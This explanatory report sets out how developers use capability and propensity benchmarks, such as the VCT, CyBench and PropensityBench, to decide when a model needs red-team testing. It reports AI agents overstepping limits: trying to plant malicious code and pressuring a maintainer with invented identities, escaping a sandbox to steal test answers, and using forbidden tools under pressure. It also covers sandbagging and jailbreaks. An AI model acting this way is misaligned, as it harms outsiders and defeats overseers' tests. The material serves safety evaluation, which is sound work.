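# Using capability and propensity benchmarks to decide when an AI model needs deeper red-team testing

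## What capability, propensity and red-team tests measure, and why they are run in stages

Developers of large AI models test new versions for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before releasing them. Some tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and score in hours. Others are red-team evaluations, in which specialists probe a model for weeks and change their approach as they learn how it responds. A developer can run benchmarks on every version but rarely has the specialists or the time to red-team them all.

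Suppose a developer finishes a new version of a model on Monday and has a day's worth of benchmark scores by Tuesday evening. The developer must then decide whether the model also needs red-team testing, which would take several weeks.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum period of safety testing before a developer may put a new model version to any other use inside the company. The period would be 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later. It might have to grow because more capable models have problems that short tests rarely reveal. The proposal covers only model families with a version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so someone must still make a quick judgement at the start, using fast, cheap tests to decide which models need slow, expensive ones. An escalation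 rule sets the criterion for that decision in advance by requiring deeper testing when a score reaches a stated level.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, may be able to break into a server. It may do so without anyone asking, and a filter may stop it.

Capability is what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance. To find out whether the agent can break into a server, testers give it a practice server, suitable tools, plenty of computing time and several attempts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it in a test). A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the prompt was poor,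 a tool was missing or the model refused. Testers try to close the gap between competence and performance with better prompts and tools, more computing time or extra training, which is called elicitation. They can never be sure they have closed it, so capability tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, as Grey and Segerie point out in *Safety by Measurement* (2025).

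Propensity is how often a model acts in a given harmful way, under stated conditions, when it is able to but has an alternative. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website, and the agent finds that it lacks a password. It could ask the user for the password or break into the server where it is stored. If it breaks in on 3 runs out of 100, its propensity in those conditions is 3%. Capability scores alone would not predict that figure. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, argue that comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities is not enough to explain behaviour, especially for agents. In experiments on traits such as risk aversion, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities but different propensities. Both works use "propensity" for any systematic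 tendency, including harmless ones, but an escalation rule needs only the harmful ones.

Developers have more practice testing capabilities than propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk report on a code-writing model, gives propensities a chapter and argues that knowing a model's propensities as well as its capabilities makes risk assessment more reliable. But it reports only one propensity test, on honesty, and calls it an initial step.

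A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour. For the coding agent, it might be a filter that blocks commands resembling an attack, or a monitor that alerts staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes blocking, monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment). Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is also a safeguard, but it changes the model's propensity, so testers cannot simply switch it off as they can a filter.

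In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, the three diverged. The institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and misuse filters off, and reviewed 122 runs across seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The institute said that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations (quoted in Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm (technical paper quoted in Willison, 2026).

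So the agents had some propensity to attack outsiders but were not capable enough to succeed on those occasions, and the filters that might have stopped them were off. The overall rate of 10 in 122 runs, about 8%, is a poor guide to any one model because 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The stated conditions matter as much as the rate. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its model Claude was doing cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the open internet. If a model attacks a server that its instructions present as fake, that is weak evidence of how often it would attack one it believed was real.

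### Misuse and the model's own misconduct

Propensity means something different depending on whether a person or the model initiates a break-in. In misuse, a person asks the agent to attack someone else's server, and propensity is how often the agent complies. In the model's own misconduct, nobody asks for an attack, and propensity is how often the agent attacks anyway, perhaps as a shortcut in a harmless task.

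A low rate is less reassuring for misuse. If a model refuses 99 harmful requests in 100, a determined person can keep asking, reword the request or disguise it (called jailbreaking). Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, judged virtually all guardrails at the time unreliable, because users could get past them with jailbreaks or undo them with further training. They concluded that some risk thresholds should ignore guardrails. Safeguards may have improved since February 2025, but the argument still applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. For misuse, capability is therefore a better guide than propensity to what a skilled adversary could eventually obtain.

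No adversary is involved in a model's own misconduct, so the rate measured under ordinary instructions is much more informative than it is for misuse. Testers still have to consider that rate alongside the scale of use. An agent that breaks into a server once in 10,000 runs would do so about 100 times a day if customers ran it a million times a day.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for humans losing control of an AI system: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. It adds that the propensity could arise by accident or because a person designed or instructed the system to undermine control. Misuse by a person and misconduct by a model can therefore overlap.

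### Benchmarks, red-team evaluations and uplift trials

Three kinds of test supply most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. A red-team evaluation is open-ended adversarial testing by people or tools that adapt to what the model does. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

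| | Benchmark | Red-team evaluation | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | High, mostly expert labour | High, with many participants to recruit and grade |
| Speed | Hours to a day | Weeks | Slow, since recruitment comes first |
| Realism | Limited: fixed tasks, little back-and-forth | Higher: testers pursue a goal and adapt | High for misuse, little bearing on the model's own misconduct |
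| Secrecy | Questions often public | Usually closed, so testers can use sensitive details | Results publishable, hazardous tasks withheld |

Automation makes benchmarks inexpensive to run, but it also causes their main weakness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes automated tests as broad and reproducible but poor at modelling real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails, and asks another question.

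Benchmarks also have a statistical limit. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a clean benchmark result can shift belief about a model's safety, and found current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For example, a 500-item benchmark will almost certainly catch a model that misbehaves once in 20 trials, but will miss one that misbehaves once in 10,000 about 95% of the time. Kaur's bound also applies to red teams. The strength of their evidence depends on how much more often a procedure produces failures in a dangerous model than in a safe one, so a high count of successful attacks proves little by itself.

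Red teams are worth their higher price because they can adapt, designing inputs for one particular system and searching for its worst behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that red-team results also depend heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated red-teaming blurs the line with safety benchmarks, while manual work remains critical for finding new kinds of attack. Adaptation is a workable way to separate red-teaming from benchmarks, so a program that sends every model the same list of jailbreaks is a benchmark even if its makers call it red-teaming.

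Neither method measures how much the model helps a person who means harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-team exercises stop once harmful content appears and rarely check what the same person could have done with a web search. Uplift trials make that comparison. In a March 2026 trial described by Zhang, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone.

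Such trials are easy to spoil. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the examples of control-group members secretly using a model and developers updating the model partway through. Trials are also far too slow to repeat for each new version.

Secrecy matters most in biology and weapons testing. A benchmark is most useful when many people can run it and compare results, which usually means publishing the questions and answers. But a question that tested the hardest steps in making a pathogen would, together with its answer, teach readers those steps. Public benchmarks must therefore leave out the most sensitive details and test related knowledge, such as general laboratory skills. A high score shows that a model is strong in the field, but not whether it could help with the dangerous steps. Published questions can also leak into training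 data and inflate later scores.

Raman and colleagues consider red teams more accurate because a closed red team can ask the sensitive questions directly. But because the testing is closed, outsiders have trouble checking the work or comparing one developer's results with another's.

### The Berkeley proposal

These differences suggest using the tests in sequence, as Barrett and colleagues at UC Berkeley proposed in 2024. As Raman and colleagues summarise the proposal, developers would use open benchmarks as a quick, inexpensive first check of capability, then run an in-depth red-team evaluation if the score indicated high dual-use potential, meaning ability that serves harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

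The order makes sense because the first test's two possible errors have very different consequences. A false alarm sends a harmless model to the red team, which wastes some weeks of expert time but then corrects the mistake. A missed hazard is more serious because a dangerous model that scores low never reaches the red team, and no later stage corrects the error. The first test should therefore be cheap to run and should flag models even on weak evidence of danger.

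Anthropic followed the same logic when it searched its records for incidents like the four already known to involve Claude. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with crude signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those more closely, found the four known incidents again and found no others as serious. That many false alarms is workable when a machine does the second stage, but the cut-off must be set far more carefully when human experts do it.

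The proposal has two weak points. It works only if red-team findings rise with benchmark scores, which evaluators have to check for each kind of risk. It also screens only for capability, so it could miss a moderately capable model that is unusually likely to act on its own. Adding a propensity score is meant to catch such models.

### Two thresholds

The term "threshold" is used for two different things. The escalation threshold is the benchmark result at which deeper evaluation must begin. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. For the coding agent, a policy might require a red-team evaluation once the agent solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks (an invented figure), and stronger safeguards once it can break into well-defended servers without help. At 60%, the developer can no longer rule out that the agent has this capability,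 though the score doesn't prove that it does.

The escalation threshold should be set well below the capability threshold, to leave a safety margin for measurement error and later improvement. Raman and colleagues similarly distinguish detectable from substantial increases in risk. They want small gains in capability to trigger broader or deeper testing, but they do not think developers should treat every small gain as intolerable.

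The field uses these terms more loosely. Zhang describes capability thresholds that each trigger both additional scrutiny and additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's policy has separate "alert thresholds" for early-warning tests. These alert thresholds are much closer to an escalation threshold.

A test result above the escalation threshold means that the developer must start red-team testing. It does not yet mean that the model needs stronger safeguards, though the developer can add them without waiting for the red team's findings. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers did so in 2025, after their models set off early warnings or they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

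## Capability benchmarks as the first signal

A benchmark produces a score, such as 58% on a virology test. Whether that score is alarming depends on what the questions measure, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best answers, and how people and earlier models score on the same test.

### From a threat to a score

To design a useful test, specialists first write out how an attack would unfold (threat modelling) and look for the steps where most would-be attackers fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on practice among large AI developers, calls these steps bottlenecks. Laboratory skill is one example, because a novice may find a published method but be unable to make it work. A good benchmark task represents a bottleneck. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment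 without supplying centrifuges or fissile material, so a test of enrichment physics would be a poor choice for nuclear weapons.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, covers the laboratory bottleneck. According to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench web page that tracks scores, the questions describe experiments, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the test was meant to measure knowledge that researchers pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations, not from textbooks. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

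CyBench, a long-standing choice for testing hacking ability, contains 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four competitions. The player receives a deliberately flawed program or server and must exploit the flaw to find hidden text, called the flag, which a computer can check instantly. But in a real attack, nobody has planted a flaw in the target or guaranteed that it can be found.

Once testers have the tasks, they elicit the model's best performance. In cyber tests they give it a terminal, hacking tools and enough computing time. In biology the main obstacle is that models refuse, so some developers keep a "helpful-only" version with the refusal training removed or reduced. Anthropic used one for several of its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, because refusals had lowered the scores. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the elicitation effort to what the relevant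 adversaries could realistically achieve, which might mean common jailbreaks for a novice and retraining the model for a well-funded group.

The raw score then needs a comparison. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the VCT's first results, reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them.

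| Test-taker | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

Human baselines vary considerably between tests. On the private question sets used in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. "Expert level" therefore means 22% on one test and 48% on another. The baseline also depends on how much time the experts had, what they could look up and whether they had a financial incentive to do well.

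Even scores on different versions of the same test may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a text-only part of the VCT, which leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that need images. A developer that compared a score on the remaining 107 questions with another model's score on the full test would be comparing results from different sets of questions.

Finally, testers report the uncertainty in their scores. The UK AI Security Institute normally runs each task 10 times per model and adds error bars. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the test. On a 279-question test, a score of 58% has a 95% margin of roughly 6 percentage points either way, so the table does not show that Mythos 5.1 is better at virology than Opus 5. The software that runs the test also affects scores.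 When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful.

### What low and high scores can show

Suppose a novice cannot produce a dangerous virus without help troubleshooting failed experiments. Any model that could guide the novice through the whole process must then be good at troubleshooting. If a model does badly on a fair test of troubleshooting, the developer can rule out that danger.

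That argument holds only if the task is necessary for the harm. It fails if the attacker already has the skill, or can get it from a second model. It also fails if the model can help in another way. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at devising new biological threats but makes another part of the work easier.

The argument also depends on strong elicitation. In a hypothetical case, testers think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a harmless model would score low 80% of the time. If elicitation is good enough that a dangerous model would score low only 10% of the time, a low score reduces the chance of danger from 20% to about 3%. If elicitation is so weak that a dangerous model would score low half the time, a low score reduces it only to about 14%.

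With the better elicitation, a high score would raise the chance of danger to about 53%, which justifies sending the model to a red team but is too low to conclude that the model is dangerous. A high score proves that the model can do the tasks in the test. Causing harm usually also requires things like materials, physical skill and a long series of correct decisions, so the score means only that the danger can't be ruled out.

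In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored far above the human average on the VCT, and it scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic concluded from these and its other tests only that the model "may cross" its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Biology experts who worked with a helpful-only version gave it a median of 2 on a 0-to-4 scale of usefulness, and reviewers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more. A multiple-choice test would not have shown how those errors affect a long project.

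OpenAI's announcements about its Astra model show the difference between being unable to rule out a capability and concluding that a model has it. Before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out capabilities at its highest level of cyber risk. By September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it had concluded that the model did reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A benchmark can support the first claim, which is enough to start a deeper evaluation, but the second needs much more evidence.

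Ruling out danger is getting harder as models improve. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be unable to show clearly, with its existing methods, that a model was below its next threshold.

### Comparing a new model with one already tested

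Most new versions are not the strongest model their developer has. If an earlier, stronger model went through red-team testing and the specialists judged its risk acceptable, the developer can reasonably apply that result to the new one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this relative capability assessment. A new model passes if it is weaker than one that was acceptable without any safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that was acceptable only with certain safeguards and the developer applies similar safeguards again.

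Such assessments rely mostly on automated benchmarks and take days. They can also save money, since Anthropic may skip the more expensive uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released with the model in June, describes such a case. The model was the best of its class but less capable than the company's larger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, relies on a closer comparison, with Mythos 5.1. The company found only modest differences between the two models in chemistry and biology, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. It released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for comparable models.

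The method has a serious weakness when each model is slightly better than the last. If five successive versions each gain 3 points on the VCT, each will fall within the margin of error of the one before, but the fifth will be 15 points ahead of the model the red team examined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology results, which improve modestly with every release. He agrees that the latest model probably does not cross the next threshold, but wants the company to state what higher number would have crossed it.

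A developer can limit this drift by comparing each version with the last fully evaluated model rather than with the version just before it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers may also set a total gain in performance, or a period of time, after which a full evaluation is due even if the danger seems distant. New kinds of ability need to be considered separately, because a model that has just learned to operate a computer may score no higher on a quiz than its predecessor and still be useful to an attacker in new ways.

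When a new model is about as capable as earlier ones, evaluators can reuse the earlier capability results but not the propensity results. Opus 5.5 was close to earlier models in capability, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared.

### Training compute as a coarser filter

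Developers can run a benchmark only once they have a model to test, but they can estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. More compute generally produces more capable models, the figure is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They do not think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

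The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Reaching the EU threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

Training compute is a poor guide to what an individual model can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and improvements made after the main training run can raise performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. A small model trained mostly on biological sequences may also be dangerous in its own field,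 so the Frontier Model Forum would not exempt specialised models from testing just because they used little compute.

Training compute is not much help in deciding whether each new version needs deeper red-teaming. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, which would give every later version built on that run the same figure, however much its abilities have changed. Compute can therefore be used to identify which model families need testing, but deciding which versions need a red team requires benchmarks.

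### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. CyBench reached that point by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran, each on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the company's cyber results.

A nearly saturated benchmark can hide a large difference in how dangerous two models are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar on the benchmarks first used to compare them, but many of those were nearly saturated. Two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, helped reveal that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. A relative assessment based on the older tests could have rated the two models as equal.

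The replacement benchmarks may not stay useful for long either. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how little warning developers may get. It tests general reasoning, not dangerous abilities, by having an agent work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A team that waited for scores to rise before starting to write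 a harder test could easily have finished too late.

A comparison score can also stop distinguishing between models before the benchmark itself does. The best VCT score in the table is 59%, so models can still improve on the test. But leading models since 2025 have all exceeded the expert average of 22.1%, so a rule that escalated every model above that average would now escalate nearly every new frontier model.

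When models score near the top of a benchmark, the usual remedy is to write harder tasks, preferably before they are needed. Tasks with several levels of difficulty, or with credit for partial progress, can also show improvement before a model completes the whole task. Both kinds are hard to write for the most capable models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not establish one. It relied instead on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models and information from Anthropic, to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Until a harder test is ready, a developer should treat a near-perfect score as a sign that the capability of concern has not been ruled out, and move to deeper red-team testing.

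### Leaked questions

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination, can recall answers it could not have worked out. Contamination alone can cause only a false alarm, where the benchmark score prompts deeper red-team testing that the model doesn't need.

Training on a benchmark's answers can do more harm in a relative assessment. Suppose the older, red-teamed model was trained on the answers and the new one was not. The new model might be more capable but score lower, and evaluators would then wrongly apply the older model's red-teaming result to it.

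Developers can find test questions in the training data and remove them from it, or reword the questions and see whether the score falls. Private tests offer stronger protection. The UK AI Security Institute keeps private chemistry and biology sets of more than 280 questions each.

Models can also find answers during the test. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took test solutions from there and used them to cheat. A score from such a run doesn't measure ability on the intended tasks, though the break-in is strong evidence of hacking ability. Testers need to keep answers out of reach, restrict network access and read the records of surprisingly good runs.

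### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Errors that lower a score are more dangerous, because they lead testers to miss hazards. The test setup alone can greatly change a score. Buntz reported that the version of Astra that scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 scored 99.9% when testers used an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. According to the UK AI Security Institute, in late 2024 the best outside tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model act in many steps) raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%. The institute acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

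Refusals cause a similar error. A model that could answer 60% of a test correctly but refuses half the questions may score only 30%. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. It corrects its comparisons for refusals, but the correction is an estimate because the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

It is better to remove the safeguards that can lower a model's benchmark scores. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the model got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on three of four knowledge benchmarks. Testing a helpful-only version also reduces the model's own refusals, though Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or did poorly on a small fraction of tasks.

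Even results from a good setup will become outdated. Users may discover better prompts and tools within months of a release, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing a margin for such improvements or giving each result an expiry date. After that date, the developer would repeat the test with the newer methods, even if the model had not changed.

A model might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of models trying it spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, and later models are more capable and often better at recognising tests.

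Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as a model that fails easy questions while solving harder ones or does much worse on one test than on a closely related one. They can also examine the model's reasoning and give it further training on similar tasks to bring out withheld ability. They should investigate an unexpectedly low score just as they would an unexpectedly high one. If they cannot tell whether a low score reflects a faulty setup, deliberate underperformance or a real lack of ability, they cannot use it to rule out the capability, and the model should go to the red team.

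## Propensity benchmarks as the second signal

Propensity benchmarks estimate how often a model would use its abilities to do harm, which capability scores don't show. Testers give the model a choice and count how often it takes the harmful option. The count depends heavily on how they set up the choice.

### How PropensityBench works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, November 2025) tested 12 models on 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself, gathering resources or resisting control. In each scenario, the model works as an agent in an invented workplace and can finish its job with either a safe tool or a forbidden one. The instructions prohibit the forbidden tool by name and describe the damage it would cause.

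Neither tool does anything outside the simulation. A model that cannot break into a server by itself can still call a tool that is supposed to do so, so testers can find a harmful tendency before the model has the matching ability.

A run goes like this:

1. The model receives its task and uses other tools to look up the information that the safe tool needs.
2. It calls the safe tool, which returns an error. The error message blames the software behind the tool, so the model has no reason to look for a mistake in its own call. The safe tool fails every time.
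3. The model can try again, send a message, give up or call the forbidden tool, which works. It has up to 12 turns.
4. If it has not used the forbidden tool, it receives a message urging it to finish the job, and gets up to 12 more turns. There are up to twelve of these messages, each applying more pressure than the last. The early ones come from automated systems and the late ones from executives or board members.

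The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The longest possible run has 13 stages and 156 turns.

Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to the agent's own future, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away. Running every scenario with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tests. The team calls the weaker-oversight messages "evaluation awareness", but these messages only tell the model that fewer people are checking its work. The term usually means a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, which is a separate problem.

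The score is a simple proportion:

PropensityScore = scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool ÷ all scenarios tested

The team calculates it for each of the four fields and averages the results, so that each field counts equally. A run counts toward the score if the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. A model with a 5% chance of using the tool at each of 13 stages would therefore score about 49% (1 − 0.95<sup>13</sup>). Reading that score as the chance of misconduct at each decision would overestimate the chance by a factor of about ten.

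### What the scores showed

The team ran the models without pressure messages, then with all twelve. It also repeated the full-pressure runs with a harmless name for the forbidden tool. In one scenario, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
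|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost equally safe. Under full pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool about seven times as often as o3. A developer that tested only without pressure would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

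The harmless name affected o4-mini most, nearly quadrupling its score. That model seems to have reacted more to the alarming name than to the written warning, and dangerous functions in real software often have bland names. o4-mini did much better than o3-mini with the original names but worse with the harmless ones.

Asking the models about the rules would have revealed none of this. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, they answered "no" on average more than 99% of the time.

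The overall score also hides differences between fields. Under full pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of biology scenarios and 31.3% of cybersecurity scenarios. A developer deciding whether to call in cybersecurity specialists should use the 31.3% figure rather than the 15.8% average.

None of these models is newer than 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. The scores are useful for understanding the method, but not for judging how a current model behaves.

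### Whether the failing safe tool forces the result

One objection is that the benchmark leaves the model no legitimate way to succeed. In most workplaces, someone eventually fixes a broken tool or a colleague suggests another way. In the benchmark, the safe tool never works, and increasingly senior people keep demanding a result. The forbidden tool is also easier to use, because the model doesn't have to gather the information that the safe tool requires.

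But the model can keep reporting the error or stop instead of finishing the job. Under full pressure, o3 avoided the forbidden tool in 89.5% of scenarios, so the design does not make misuse inevitable. The broken tool alone also cannot explain the rise from 18.6% to 46.9%, because it is just as broken in the runs without pressure.

Part of that rise may still come from longer runs. A full-pressure run has up to 13 stages, compared with one in a no-pressure run, so the model gets many more chances to misbehave. The team found that for some models more than 90% of forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages matter. Comparing these runs with ones that use twelve neutral reminders would show how much of the effect comes from pressure rather than from being asked again.

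When a model gives up, the run moves straight to the next pressure message, so a model may have to give up 13 times to stay within the rules. GPT-4o declared it was giving up at about 52% of stages, more than any other model, yet it scored 46.1%. In the runs where GPT-4o used the forbidden tool, it did so at the sixth pressure message on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did so at the first. The score counts early and late failures the same, so a developer would learn more by also recording whether the model's first response was to stop and at which stage it used the forbidden tool.

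A model may behave better when it can refer a decision to a person. *GAIN* (2026) tests models on decisions where following a rule conflicts with reaching a goal, and gives them that option. GPT-5 referred the decision in 31.3% of cases without pressure and in 54% to 72% of cases under pressure. PropensityBench may therefore overstate the risk from an agent that can always refer decisions to a supervisor.

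Agents sometimes face tasks they cannot complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

PropensityBench is best understood as a stress test that can show which models break rules under pressure. A high score is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it cannot predict how often the model would break rules in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to predicting this, using seven tasks in more realistic settings. It measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts under ordinary conditions, then adds controlled amounts of pressure.

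### Why a score needs its conditions

One strong result is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but not to establish its propensity, which can vary with the instructions. The same model may break a rule in 2% of runs with one set of instructions and 40% with another.

Instructions alone can substantially change the result of a propensity benchmark. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes experiments in which researchers prompted models towards or away from a trait at several strengths. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between prompt strength and the measured tendency was at least 0.9. One exception was Llama 3.2, which still tended not to answer questions beyond its knowledge even when the prompt encouraged it to.

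The kind of pressure matters too, and it can affect models differently from people. In *GAIN*, offering people a personal reward raised the rate at which they broke the rule from 10.9% to 20.1%. Under the same offer, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. A benchmark that used only bribes would have made these models look safer than people, but would not have tested how they respond to a deadline or an order from a superior.

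A user who insists that an agent is wrong may be right, so a benchmark that counted every reversal as a failure would favour a model that never accepted corrections. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested whether seven models gave way more readily to valid corrections than to manipulation, and only the GPT-6 models separated the two well.

A propensity score should come with a record of the model version, its instructions, the tools and their names, the other actions available to it, the pressure put on it, the length of the run and any active safeguards. If a developer changes any of the other conditions between model versions, the developer cannot tell whether a lower score means the model is better. The simplest solution is to rerun the old model under the new conditions.

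### Honesty, refusal and jailbreak benchmarks

Developers often report PropensityBench-style results alongside other safety benchmarks, some of which measure a tendency and some a safeguard.

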